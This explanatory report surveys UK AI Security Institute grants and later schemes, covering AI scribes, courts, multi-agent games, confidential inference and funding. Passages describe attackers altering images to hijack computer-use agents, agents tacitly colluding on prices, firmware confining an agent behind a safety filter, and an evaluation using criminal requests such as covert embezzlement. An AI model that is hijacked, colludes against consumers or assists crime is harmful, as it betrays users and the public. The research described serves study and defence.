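Here p is the expected probability, and y is 1 if the AI reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't. With p at 10%, a positive result adds about 0.60 and a negative result subtracts about 0.10. While the AI behaves as expected, the negative results keep the total low. If it starts reporting the finding too often, the total climbs until it crosses a limit and sets off an alarm. The team ran 5,000 simulations for each finding and set the limit so that false alarms would occur about 5% of the time.

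The AI's results stayed stable for most findings, and the unusual images mostly had quality problems that staff could fix. Four readers at each trust also judged 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months, accepting or rejecting the AI's whole report on each one. Their agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, although neither supplier had updated its model. Luis and colleagues see the rise as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. *The Intelligence Layer* gives a rise of 15% over three months, apparently from the same work.

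The readers may instead have learned when the software was reliable, in which case more agreement would be an improvement. The study can't show which explanation is correct because it did not measure whether the readers' decisions were right. It also had only four readers per trust. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the team extracted one trust's data too late, so it could report two of its three measures only for the other trust. An incident investigator could easily lose data in the same way.

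A comparable measure for scribes would be the share of drafts that doctors change before signing. If that share fell from 40% to 10% without a software update, the hospital would have good reason to check whether doctors had stopped reading the drafts. But this monitoring only detects change, so it would miss a scribe that has invented telephone examinations since its first day. To find such a fault, somebody has to compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

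Members of the public asked for something similar in a discussion that Newton's Tree commissioned in March 2026. According to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026), many of the 41 participants wanted regular audits and spot checks and thought national bodies should provide assurance. They also wanted the NHS rather than the suppliers to remain accountable for the records. The call for oversight suits Newton's Tree, which sells monitoring, but it is still reasonable because a single clinic has too few cases to find a rare error. Digital Health does not connect the discussion with CLIO.

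Most AI scribe errors are repeated product failures rather than systemic ones, since a wrong note usually harms only the patient it describes. An error spreads to a limited extent when the note follows the patient to another hospital. Three large NHS trusts use the same Oracle product, as mHealthSpot reports in *Oracle’s AI scribe goes live across NHS hospitals after pilot program*. They therefore meet the test of a shared model, and a bad update could affect all three. A simultaneous breakdown would be more clearly systemic if the hospitals no longer had enough staff to write notes by hand.

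It is unclear how many of the 19 suppliers depend on the same few language models. If many do, a hospital that switches supplier may keep the same faults. *One note in three* ran identical consultations through competing products, which is a good way to look for this because products that share a model would probably make some of the same mistakes. CLIO's plan to monitor several suppliers would also work well for this.

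### AI agents and the courts

John Keers, Jun Liu and Niall McCarroll lead Ulster University's project on AI agents in judicial decision-making, which received the full £200,000. The team set out to write ethical guidelines and policy recommendations to protect fairness, transparency and judicial independence, starting with the courts of England and Wales. Ulster reports that the programme received 451 applications, which would put the success rate at 4.4%, well below the rate implied by the institute's figure of "over 300".

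Ulster University's *Research Associate in AI-Assisted Legal Decision Making*, a job advertisement, gives a better idea of the method. It calls the work "Project Hercules" and places it in early neutral evaluation, in which a neutral person, often a judge, hears a short version of each side's case and gives a non-binding opinion on the likely result. The opinion helps the two sides decide whether to settle. This is a sensible place to study AI, because people can reject a bad opinion and go to trial.

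Keers said when the project began that AI was not yet used for judicial decisions, and that safeguards should come first. However, in Responsible AI UK's *Addressing socio-technical limitations of LLMs for medical and social computing*, Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London points out that British judges may use language models to summarise cases. A summary that leaves out a tenant's best argument could change the result even though the judge decides, much as a scribe's note can affect a treatment.

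If one judge relies on a poor summary, a higher court can correct the error. This works less well if both courts use the same model, since the second summary may leave out the same argument. Early neutral evaluation produces no judgment to appeal against. If evaluators across the country used one model that undervalued claims by people without lawyers, those people would accept low settlements, and there would be little public evidence of a pattern. Mistakes that would otherwise vary between evaluators would consistently disadvantage the same group. Judges already differ from each other, though, and a well-tested common model might treat similar cases more alike.

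According to Ulster University's *Exploring Agentic AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) and *CLT Team Presents AI and Judicial Decision-Making Research in Vienna* (2025), the team shared early findings at a Lisbon conference and early insights in Vienna a few weeks later. Neither the planned guidelines nor any test results are readily available. The team may have had little time, since Ulster was accepting applications for two research posts until 14 April 2025, more than two months after the programme's planned start.

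### Artificial scenes for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars need examples of dangerous situations, such as a child running into the road in fog. These situations are rarely recorded, and nobody can safely stage enough of them. Generative AI can produce large numbers of artificial driving scenes instead, but if the scenes are wrong, a car may learn the wrong behaviour or pass a test it should have failed.

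*OmniDrive* (2026), which presents one such generator, warns that models trained on synthetic data may develop systematic biases, for example because rare weather or certain pedestrian behaviour appears too seldom. It recommends a dedicated audit of coverage and bias before deploying any system that relies on the generator's output.

Qian Lu, Vasile Palade and Huw Davis of Coventry University studied these problems in a project called SynSafe-AV, with the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA as a partner. The university's *Systemic Risk of Using AI-Generated Synthetic Data in Autonomous Vehicle Development* describes a plan to trace flaws in the data through individual cars, fleets and whole road networks. The team also wanted to know whether the flaws would increase social inequality. The same source gives the project's value as £253,000, which is above the £200,000 cap and so probably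 includes a contribution from the university or its partner.

The plan names two simulators, CarMaker for the driving of a single vehicle and SUMO for traffic on a network of roads. A researcher could use CarMaker to see how a car trained on flawed scenes brakes at a wet junction, then use SUMO to see what happens to traffic when one car in ten brakes that way.

If all the affected cars come from one manufacturer, the case resembles an ordinary recall, but shared training data could make it larger. The *OmniDrive* team releases its code and model under an open licence, so competing manufacturers could train on scenes from the same generator and end up with the same blind spot. Having several makes of car on its roads would then do little to make a city safer.

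In traffic, the harm also reaches people who have nothing to do with the data. Cars that stop without reason can block an ambulance with a human driver, and Coventry lists emergency services among the things at risk. Of the five projects, this one has the clearest account of how a technical fault might spread.

As a safeguard, the project planned to develop a framework for assessing risk, with standard tests and proposals for regulation. Coventry University's *Systemic AI Safety via Risk Assessment of Synthetic Data* lists the project as finished at the end of January 2026. Neither the framework nor any simulation results are readily available, so it is unclear how large the effect on traffic would be.

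### Investment advice and education

Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis of the University of Edinburgh lead AEGIS, the Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies. Little is public about it beyond the title, and no description of a test or result is readily available. An investment guide could be for savers, fund managers or the officials who supervise them, and each would need different safeguards.

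An AI guide that recommends a risky fund to a retired saver has made an ordinary mistake, which it may repeat with many savers. The wider risk is that a guide also harms people who don't use it. Suppose 50,000 people follow one guide, and each has £10,000 in the same bond fund. If the guide advises them all to sell on the same morning, the fund has to raise £500 million. It sells bonds, their price falls, and a pension scheme that has never used the guide loses money.

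Here the harm spreads through prices and can occur without any mistake. Selling might be sensible advice for each saver individually, so testing the guide on one customer at a time would miss the problem. The institute returned to this problem in its later work on financial instability. It can also arise without AI. In 2022 many British pension funds with similar strategies had to sell government bonds at the same time, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy them.

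BRA(AI)N (Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation) is led by Farhana Ferdousi Liza and Katherine Deane of the University of East Anglia and Shoaib Ahmed of the University of Sussex Business School. Its title doesn't mention a sector, but it may be the education project. The AI Security Institute named six high-stakes domains when it announced the awards. Other projects cover healthcare, finance, law, transport and high-hazard industries, but none of their titles fits education, the sixth.

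Liza's interests are consistent with this but do not confirm it. The University of East Anglia lists education among them, along with mental healthcare, the public sector and social media. The university dates the project from 5 February 2025 to 31 March 2026. Liza published papers on misinformation and on simulating reasoning during that time, but the university does not link them to the grant.

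Both kinds of failure are possible in education. A chatbot that explains fractions badly may confuse pupils in a thousand classrooms, but each teacher can correct the mistake separately. An exam board that used a single model to mark essays could unfairly favour one style of writing across the country. Because universities compare applicants, a mark that is too high for one pupil can cause another to lose a place.

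## Funded projects on AI agents and secure computing

The remaining six grants went to projects closer to computer science. Four are about AI agents. One is about what a machine should do when no option is best, and another is about keeping data secret while software from several companies processes it.

In the bond fund example, the harm came from many people following the same guide. Agents can also cause harm together without sharing a model or making a mistake, because each can serve its own user well while their combined actions leave everyone worse off.

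### When serving each user hurts them all

Yali Du of King's College London leads a project on how groups of agents cooperate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), by Willis, Zhao, Du and colleagues, describes many AI assistants using one online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can send as many requests as possible for its user, or hold back so that the service stays fast for everyone. The assistants can't negotiate, and they act too quickly for users to approve each request. In a similar real case, AI crawlers competing for training data overloaded some small code-hosting sites and took them offline.

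The simplest game in the paper, the public goods game, has the same structure. Each player has one unit and either contributes it to a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor k, and all n players share it equally, including those who gave nothing. If c players contribute, each player's payoff is:

payoff = (k × c / n) + 1 if the player kept the unit

With four players and k = 2, a contributed unit grows to two, but the contributor gets back only half a unit. The table shows what one player earns, depending on what the other three do.

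| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Keeping the unit always earns the user 0.5 more, so an assistant that maximizes its user's payoff keeps it. If all four assistants do this, each user gets 1 instead of a possible 2.

Over several rounds, a player can do better by contributing only as long as others do. Willis and colleagues therefore had their agents play 20 rounds. They asked each model for a strategy in plain English and then had the same model turn it into a program. A developer can read the strategy before anyone uses it, and the programs take little enough computing power to run in groups of hundreds. In half the prompts, the researchers asked for a selfish strategy, and in the other half for one that put the group first.

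The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which newer versions have since replaced. They produced 9,216 strategies for three games. In one, a disaster strikes unless at least half the players pay to prevent it. Another involves a shared resource, such as a forest. If four players all limit what they take, the forest regrows and each can take 2 units every round. If they all take as much as they can in the first round, each gets 4 units and then nothing for the remaining 19 rounds.

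No model did best in every game. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies did well even in entirely selfish groups, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result when most of the group was selfish. But in the forest game with 64 players, Gemini's strategies reached only half the possible welfare even when all of them were supposed to put the group first.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could switch to a more successful assistant. Each user compared results with a random other user and copied that person's model and attitude with this probability:

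probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(other user's payoff − own payoff))

Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, so a user with the lowest payoff copied someone with the highest 73% of the time. Users copied someone with an equal payoff half the time. The table gives averages from the end of 100 simulations of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Unselfish users, groups of 4 | Unselfish users, groups of 64 |
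|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Disaster prevention | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups probably did better because some happened to contain only unselfish assistants, which earned a lot and attracted imitators. If half of all assistants are unselfish, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only unselfish ones. With groups of 64, this practically never happens.

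The ranking of the models is now mainly of historical interest, but the incentive in the first table would be the same for a better model. It is less certain how strongly that incentive applies outside the game, where users may stay with a familiar brand and agents may be able to talk to each other or recognise a partner that cheated them before. Willis and colleagues present their results as a sign of risk, not a forecast, and suggest reputation systems and communication channels as possible remedies. They credit a research council grant, UKRI849, without naming the programme, but the subject and Du's part in the paper fit the award.

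### Collusion that nobody designed

Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh lead a project on agents in competitive and cooperative games. The AI Security Institute expected it to explore how competition or collusion might arise "without designer intent". Results that credit the grant are hard to find, so the following example is hypothetical.

Two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner has an agent that sets the price every morning to earn as much as possible. If both charge a high price, each station makes £1,000 a day. If both charge a low price, each makes £600. If only one charges a low price, it makes £1,400 and the other makes £200.

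On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price. But suppose each agent responds to a price cut by charging the low price from the next day on. The station that cuts first gains £400 that day and loses £400 on every later day, so by the third day it is worse off than if it had kept the high price. Agents that learn from experience may discover this and both stay at the high price. Drivers then pay what they would pay under a cartel, even though the owners made no agreement and the agents never exchanged a message.

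That makes the collusion hard to prove, since an investigator will find no agreement. It would be more useful to run the agents against each other in a simulation before using them, and check whether their prices stay well above costs. Unlike in the public goods game, where users suffer because their agents fail to cooperate, the drivers here suffer because the agents cooperate successfully, a danger of cooperative AI that Hendrycks and Woodside noted.

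### Agents in a telecoms network

Agents with a common goal can also miscoordinate, taking incompatible actions because they have different information. Syed Ali Raza Zaidi, Zeinab Nezami and Maryam Hafeez of the University of Leeds lead a project on agents in telecoms. With other colleagues, they published *Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Nezami, Bano and colleagues, 2025), which is about miscoordination and credits a grant for work on agent cooperation and telecom safety.

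For example, one agent may reserve part of the radio spectrum using local measurements, while another follows a plan based on an earlier state of the network. Both plans are reasonable, but together they can cause dropped connections. No attacker is involved, and neither agent is trying to gain at the other's expense.

Nezami and colleagues built a team of five agents for mobile networks that combine equipment and software through open standards. A planner proposes solutions to a problem and a coordinator chooses one. An allocator then drafts a plan for sharing out the network's resources, a coder turns it into a program, and an analyser checks the program and can send the work back. Each agent had one of two "personas", short descriptions of its role and style, which gave 32 combinations. The researchers tested every combination on five questions in each of five runs.

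The analyser's average score rose from about 10 in the first run to between 46 and 48 from the second run on. Higher scores mean fewer or less serious problems. The agents kept a record of earlier attempts, which may explain the improvement. The figures need some caution, because Nezami and colleagues report a median of 1 and a lowest score of 5 for the first run, and a median cannot be lower than the lowest score.

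Personas clearly affected the results, though no setting was best on every measure. In one comparison, changing the coder from the default persona to a "minimalist" one raised the score for how well the program matched the plan from 73.8 to 85.6. But the results of some teams with a minimalist coder also varied the most from run to run.

Several low-scoring teams had a "strict" analyser. Nezami and colleagues take this as a sign that rigid personas make a team perform worse, but a strict analyser may give lower marks for the same work. An independent checker that marked every team by the same standard would distinguish between these explanations.

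The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model in 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The scores also measure the quality of plans and code more than the effect on callers. Researchers could measure miscoordination directly by giving two agents different views of the same simulated network and counting dropped calls.

### Agents that operate a computer

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi of the University of Oxford lead a project on agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The screen often shows material from strangers, such as web pages and emails, and an agent may mistake part of it for an instruction. *MIP against Agent* (2025) concerns images altered by attackers to hijack such agents. Its acknowledgements mention a "UK AISI Fast Grant" to Bibi, which is probably the same award under the programme's early name.

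The project's title includes "certification" as well as evaluation. An evaluator who tries 1,000 attacks learns only whether those 1,000 work. In image recognition research, a certificate is a mathematical proof that changing a picture by less than a certain amount cannot alter the program's answer.

Such a guarantee is harder to give for an agent, because every click changes what it sees next and small risks add up. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being safe, a 50-step task has about a 61% chance of being safe throughout. An attacker may also make a larger change than the certificate covers.

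### Keeping data secret from the companies that process it

Another option is to assume that some software will misbehave and to limit the information it can reveal. Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi of Imperial College London lead C3Infer, a project on confidential inference (inference means running a trained model to get an answer).

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI agent about a client's case. One company made the agent, another made the language model it uses, and a third owns the cloud computer that runs both. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), which credits the institute's grants programme, describes a similar case in which the user trusts the agent's maker but not the model's. The two makers distrust each other, nobody trusts the cloud company, and each party has something to protect.

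| Secret | Owner | Hidden from |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer | The lawyer | The model's maker and the cloud company |
| The numbers the model learned in training | The model's maker | The lawyer, the agent's maker and the cloud company |
| The agent's code | The agent's maker | The model's maker and the cloud company |

The first row is the hardest to achieve, because the model has to read the question without its maker seeing it. Existing "confidential virtual machines" keep the cloud company out of a program's memory and can prove which program started, but they don't control what the program sends out. The lawyer would have to trust all the code that handles the question. Agents make this worse because they may write and run new code as they work, which nobody can inspect in advance.

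Ghosn and Kogias (2025), in *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB*, call the amount of hardware and software that users must trust a key concern in the field. The Imperial team's answer is to control the connections between programs, so that fewer of the programs need to be trustworthy. Its system, MICA, is an extension to the firmware, the low-level software that manages the confidential machines. In the lawyer's case it would work like this:

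1. The cloud computer starts the agent, the model and a small network gateway in separate confidential machines.
2. Each machine gives the firmware a policy. The policy lists the machines with which it may share memory, which of them may read or write there, and whether they may communicate with the outside. Nobody can change the policy afterwards.
3. The firmware compares the policies. If a new machine's policy conflicts with the others, the firmware shuts that machine down. Otherwise it opens the permitted channels and blocks the rest.
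4. The firmware signs a report on the whole group, and the gateway sends it to the lawyer's computer. The lawyer's software checks the report before it sends anything confidential.
5. The question passes through the gateway to the agent and then to the model, and the answer returns the same way. The model has no channel to its maker.

The signed report, which is the certificate, contains a digital fingerprint of the software each machine started with, all the policies, and a list of the channels in use. If the chip and the firmware work as intended, the report proves that the expected programs started in protected machines and that the gateway is the only permitted way out. It does not prove that the model's answer is correct or that the gateway has no bugs. A program might also leak information through the timing of its activity, a risk that Al Sadi and colleagues leave to other defences.

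The same method can force an agent to use a safety filter. In one demonstration, the filter ran in its own machine between the agent and the model. The firmware allowed no direct channel between the agent and the model, so neither could bypass the filter, however it behaved. In another demonstration, a video passed through an encoder and then a nudity detector. A compromised encoder could have read the video but could not have sent it to an outsider.

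Al Sadi and colleagues found that MICA added modest overhead. It made the firmware 7% larger and start-up 2–4% slower. Loading a policy took about 1.5 seconds, and a report on three machines took about 0.6 seconds. Because the machines share protected memory, they don't have to encrypt messages to each other, which cut delays by a factor of 2.5 to 14.5.

*CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's earlier system, which introduced this shared memory. The system also let several machines use one copy of a language model instead of each loading its own. With three machines and a small Llama model, this cut the memory needed by 44%, from 7,800 to 4,330 megabytes.

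The speed figures are estimates. Both systems need security features from the chip designer Arm. No commercial chip had these features when Abdollahi and colleagues wrote, and they were still not widely available in 2026. The team therefore measured speed on a cheap circuit board without them and tested the functions separately in emulators.

MICA controls where data can go, so it would not stop a hijacked agent from sending a harmful message to a permitted address. Secrecy could also make accidents harder to investigate, because the cloud company cannot see what happened inside a confidential system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan want investigators to have an agent's activity logs, which the owners would have to keep and release after an incident.

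### Choices with no best option

Ruth Chang, a philosopher and professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, and the robotics researcher Nick Hawes lead "AI and Hard Choices". Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She describes such options as "on a par". One of her examples, from an interview for Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), is the choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher.

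A small improvement shows the difference between parity and equality. If the two careers were exactly equal for someone, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice. Many people would find the choice just as hard as before, so the careers were not equal. They can still be compared, since a brilliant career in philosophy is clearly better than a miserable one in law. A sceptic could reply that the person doesn't know which career is better. Chang thinks the choice can remain hard even with full information.

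A program that gives every option a single score has no way to express this. Suppose a university scores job candidates out of ten for research and teaching. Candidate A gets 9 for research and 5 for teaching, and candidate B gets 5 and 9. If research counts for a share w of the total, their scores are:

A = 9w + 5(1 − w)

B = 5w + 9(1 − w)

With w at 0.6, A wins by 7.4 to 6.6, and with w at 0.4, B wins by the same margin. If the university's values allow any weight in between, they don't determine the winner. Raising B's teaching score to 9.5 doesn't change this, because A still wins at 0.6. A third candidate with scores of 8 and 4 loses to A at every weight, so the program can handle that comparison without help.

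A simple system could decide the clear cases and pass the others to the hiring committee, though the Oxford team's may not work this way. This only approximates parity, because Chang doesn't think hard choices are just a matter of unsettled weights. She also rejects tossing a coin.

According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, the team wants its software to flag hard choices and ask a committee which values matter most. The committee's answer would decide the case and shape how the algorithm works in future. The team is also building a prototype app that guides people through hard choices in their own lives. The project was planned to last a year and use simplified "toy" models. No test results are readily available.

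Chang wants people involved because they can commit themselves. In her view, someone who commits to philosophy gains a new reason to pursue it, and a machine can't create that reason for them. She compares an AI system that always chooses for its user to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career. Perhaps none of their choices is bad, but the child ends up living the parents' idea of a good life.

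She told Cherwell that current AI systems are built on the assumption that one option must be better unless the two are equal, and that fixing this would require fundamentally changing their design. That is a fair description of software that ranks candidates by score. It seems less accurate for chatbots, which can already set out the merits of two careers without picking one, although developers often use numerical scores to train them.

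*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises two objections to Chang's proposal that a machine should stop and wait for a person. The first is that people have long let ordinary algorithms decide for them, although those algorithms could not recognise hard choices either. The second is that bringing in a person often defeats the purpose of automation.

The first objection is right that such algorithms are familiar, but people may have accepted them without noticing which choices they were giving up. The strength of the second objection depends on how often the machine stops. A hiring system that flagged 500 of 10,000 applications would still save most of the work, but if it flagged 5,000, busy staff would probably start accepting whichever candidate came first on the screen.

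## What the institute did after the first grants

Nine days after the 20 projects were due to start, the government changed the name and stated purpose of the institute funding them. The grants went ahead, and within months the institute had its own societal resilience team. The larger second round of grants is harder to trace.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

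Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's founding documents, since the 2023 policy paper named bias among the harms to evaluate. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, wanted the institute to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Kyle may still have been right about the daily work, most of which was testing models.

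Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. The warning was awkward for Kyle because he had justified the systemic safety grants by saying that AI adoption depends on public trust.

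Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact warned that if the government stopped asking what training data developers use, the most powerful internet platforms would make those decisions alone. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the closer ties with defence, arguing that frontier models themselves have security weaknesses. An army or hospital that relies on such a model takes on its weaknesses.

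Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He said his department was dealing with bias through other schemes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical" solutions to discrimination. This partly answers Birtwistle, who had asked whether anyone still planned to address such harms, but Kyle gave no budget or timetable. He also wrote that the country could not ignore the risks of AI as it spread through the economy, society and critical infrastructure. This wording is close to the 2024 definition of systemic safety, although the letter does not mention the grants.

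Bias and systemic risk are hard to separate in practice. For example, a model used in courts that disadvantages people without lawyers is both biased and a risk to an essential service. Ulster's project on the courts and Coventry's on driving data both covered fairness. The AI Security Institute announced both seven weeks after the renaming, so the new focus did not stop work the institute had already chosen. But a team applying for later funding would have had good reason to describe similar research as security research.

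### The Societal Resilience team

In May 2025, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed Societal Resilience as one of six areas of risk, alongside others such as cyber misuse and autonomous systems. It called this "a new research activity for 2025". The institute had already funded outsiders to study the subject, and now its own staff would study it too.

The agenda begins with gaps in what the government knew about how critical sectors were using AI, how fast they would adopt it, and how well the country would cope. The institute wanted to focus on the sectors that matter most in people's lives, especially where people encounter AI in ways they can't necessarily control or consent to. A patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe could be in this position. The researchers would first collect evidence through statistics and interviews, then work with experts on remedies.

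AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, a post from the summer of 2025, introduced the team and described its task as monitoring how people deploy frontier AI and assessing the risks for the government. For the team to study a risk, it had to come from current or near-term frontier AI, be able to cause serious harm, and be feasible for the team to track and reduce. The 2024 definition had no criteria for choosing between risks.

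The team started with four priorities. The last column of the table shows which of the 20 earlier grants are closest in subject to each.

| Priority | What could go wrong | Closest earlier grants |
|---|---|---|
| Critical overreliance | Energy grids, supply chains or telecoms networks fail because people depend on AI for critical decisions | SAFEHAZ; the Leeds project on telecoms agents |
| Emotional dependence | Users, especially young or vulnerable people, become attached to human-like chatbots and open to manipulation | None |
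| Fraud and crime | Criminals use AI for more convincing scams on a larger scale | None |
| Financial system instability | AI agents make connected decisions that lead to a crash or a shortage of ready money | AEGIS, possibly |

Half of the priorities therefore have no close counterpart among the 20 grants. Healthcare and justice, which had both received grants, moved to a list of further subjects the team was interested in monitoring. The list also included education, the labour market and the spread of information.

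When the institute published these priorities, the funded projects were about halfway through their 12 months. Phase one was supposed to identify promising directions, but the institute chose its priorities before the final results were in. It may have learned something from the grantees' regular meetings. It also had a reason to hurry, because it said chatbots had already influenced young people towards self-harm.

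The requirement that a risk be trackable favours harms that leave records, such as fraud, where a bank can count its customers' losses. Overreliance on software is harder to track because nobody records when control-room operators stop checking its advice. The team sensibly included overreliance on its list anyway, since it may still be a serious harm.

### Measuring how people use AI

The team plans to map where people use frontier AI, study which groups and systems are most vulnerable, develop ways to track the risks over time, and test possible remedies. The mapping would include uses that an employer has not approved. For example, a council officer might paste residents' letters into a free chatbot. The council's purchasing records would not show this, so researchers would have to ask staff or watch them work.

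A permanent team is better suited to this than a one-year project because it can repeat the same measurements as models improve. It can also combine the institute's knowledge of models with information from the rest of government. But outsiders may see less of the work. The institute's grantees had to share their results, whereas the institute, according to its research agenda, cannot publish all its methods and objectives because of their sensitivity.

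In spring 2026, AISI posted an example of this kind of measurement, an analysis of 177,000 AI agent tools. The institute presented it as a way to monitor the tasks that agents perform. A tool is software that lets an agent do more than write text, such as search a database or make a payment. Sorting tools by purpose can show where agents are starting to act. For instance, a rapid increase in payment tools would matter to anyone worried about financial instability.

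The number of tools is a limited measure of use, because people may use one popular tool more than 10,000 obscure ones. Researchers also need to know how often people use each tool. A count of public tools leaves out any that banks build for internal use, which could be the most important ones for financial stability.

In February 2026 the institute also published a pilot study, run with the government's new Future of Work Unit, on how much AI models raise workers' productivity in common tasks. The institute's list does not name the team behind either study. The phrase "societal resilience" appears in only two of the list's titles and summaries, while cyberattacks and tests of models come up often. The list is only a rough guide to the team's output, since some of its work may go straight to ministers.

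Other teams at the institute work on the same priorities. Its Human Influence researchers surveyed more than a thousand people about human-like chatbots. Most British respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it isn't human. The survey doesn't show how many of them would become attached to a chatbot that ignored their wishes, and the researchers planned further studies of people who interact with one over time.

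On crime, the institute and its government partners wrote a set of requests for technical help. Some were openly criminal, such as a request for help embezzling money from a company without the auditors noticing, and others could also have an innocent purpose. The researchers reworded the requests to produce a larger set and gave them to several models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

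The test used only single written questions and measured whether a model complied. An answer could count as substantial even if it made a crime no easier than an ordinary web search would. The institute therefore planned to compare people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. That comparison would still not show whether society can withstand AI fraud, because it would not follow a scam through to the payment to see whether the bank's checks stop it.

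### The Challenge Fund

The institute opened another grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025, before it had announced the 20 systemic safety winners. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the total as £5 million. *Navigating the uncharted* names the fund as the institute's source of money for outside work on the four resilience priorities. The fund also covers research on cyberattacks and on attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so a study of emotional dependence has to compete with research on model safety. It is unclear how the institute has divided the money.

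AISI set quite different terms from those of the systemic safety grants. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world can apply, but companies cannot, so a firm like Newton's Tree would be ineligible. The institute normally pays after it has approved a final report, but it may agree to pay in stages. A small charity may not be able to cover a researcher's salary for a year while it waits, though a university usually can.

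The process is also slower. An application can take up to 12 weeks to reach the shortlist, about six weeks to develop in full and another 12 weeks to receive a decision, and the project then starts within four weeks of signing the agreement. The total can reach about 34 weeks, compared with the ten weeks the institute had planned between the closing date and the start of the systemic safety projects. But shortlisted applicants work with a member of the institute's staff to improve their proposals. This probably produces research that the institute can use, but it also gives the institute more influence over what outside researchers study.

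### What became of phase two

The UK government promised further phases when the 2024 call opened, but no official announcement of a second phase is readily available. In September 2025 the institute's grants page listed the scheme as closed, and it still did in May 2026, with no mention of another round.

The page is weak evidence of a decision, because it was probably out of date. In May 2026 it still listed the 20 projects as under way, although Coventry's had finished months earlier. In August the institute told researchers to expect further academic grant programmes but did not give their topics.

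It is also unclear what happened to the money left over from phase one, which was at least £4.5 million. It may have gone into the Challenge Fund, which was worth a similar amount (£5 million) and opened a month after the first projects were due to start, but no official source connects the two. The Challenge Fund also couldn't provide the larger awards planned for phase two, because it had a limit of £200,000 per project.

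This matters most to teams whose work needs a further stage, such as a test of Oxford's AI Steward with human users. HSE's later contract on cognitive resilience suggests that such teams can look for money elsewhere, but it was worth only about a quarter of a full grant. AISI's FAQ has an entry on how the institute would monitor and evaluate the projects. An evaluation could show which projects deserved more money, whether from AISI or another funder.

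### More money for alignment

In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a much larger fund for research into making AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026) gives the total as £27 million, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* later put it at over £27 million for more than 60 projects. The table compares the three schemes.

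| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total | £8.5 million announced, up to £4 million of it for phase one | £5 million | Over £27 million |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Number of projects | 20 | Enough money for 25 to 100 | Over 60 |
| Who could apply | Teams led from the UK, including companies | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Researchers worldwide |

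The average alignment grant is about £450,000, more than twice the maximum for a systemic safety project. Demand does not explain the difference, since the systemic safety grants attracted at least 15 applications for each project funded, while the Alignment Project received about 13 (just over 800 in total).

Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), called the Alignment Project a "funding consortium". Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, charitable funders, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. Because much of that total is not the British government's own money, the two totals are a poor measure of how much the government values each subject.

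AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for alignment research, since customers want models that follow instructions. A better way to investigate missed diagnoses would mainly help hospitals and their patients, who are less likely to sponsor a research fund. Research on societal resilience may therefore depend more on public money than alignment research does, and the loss of a second phase may hurt it more.

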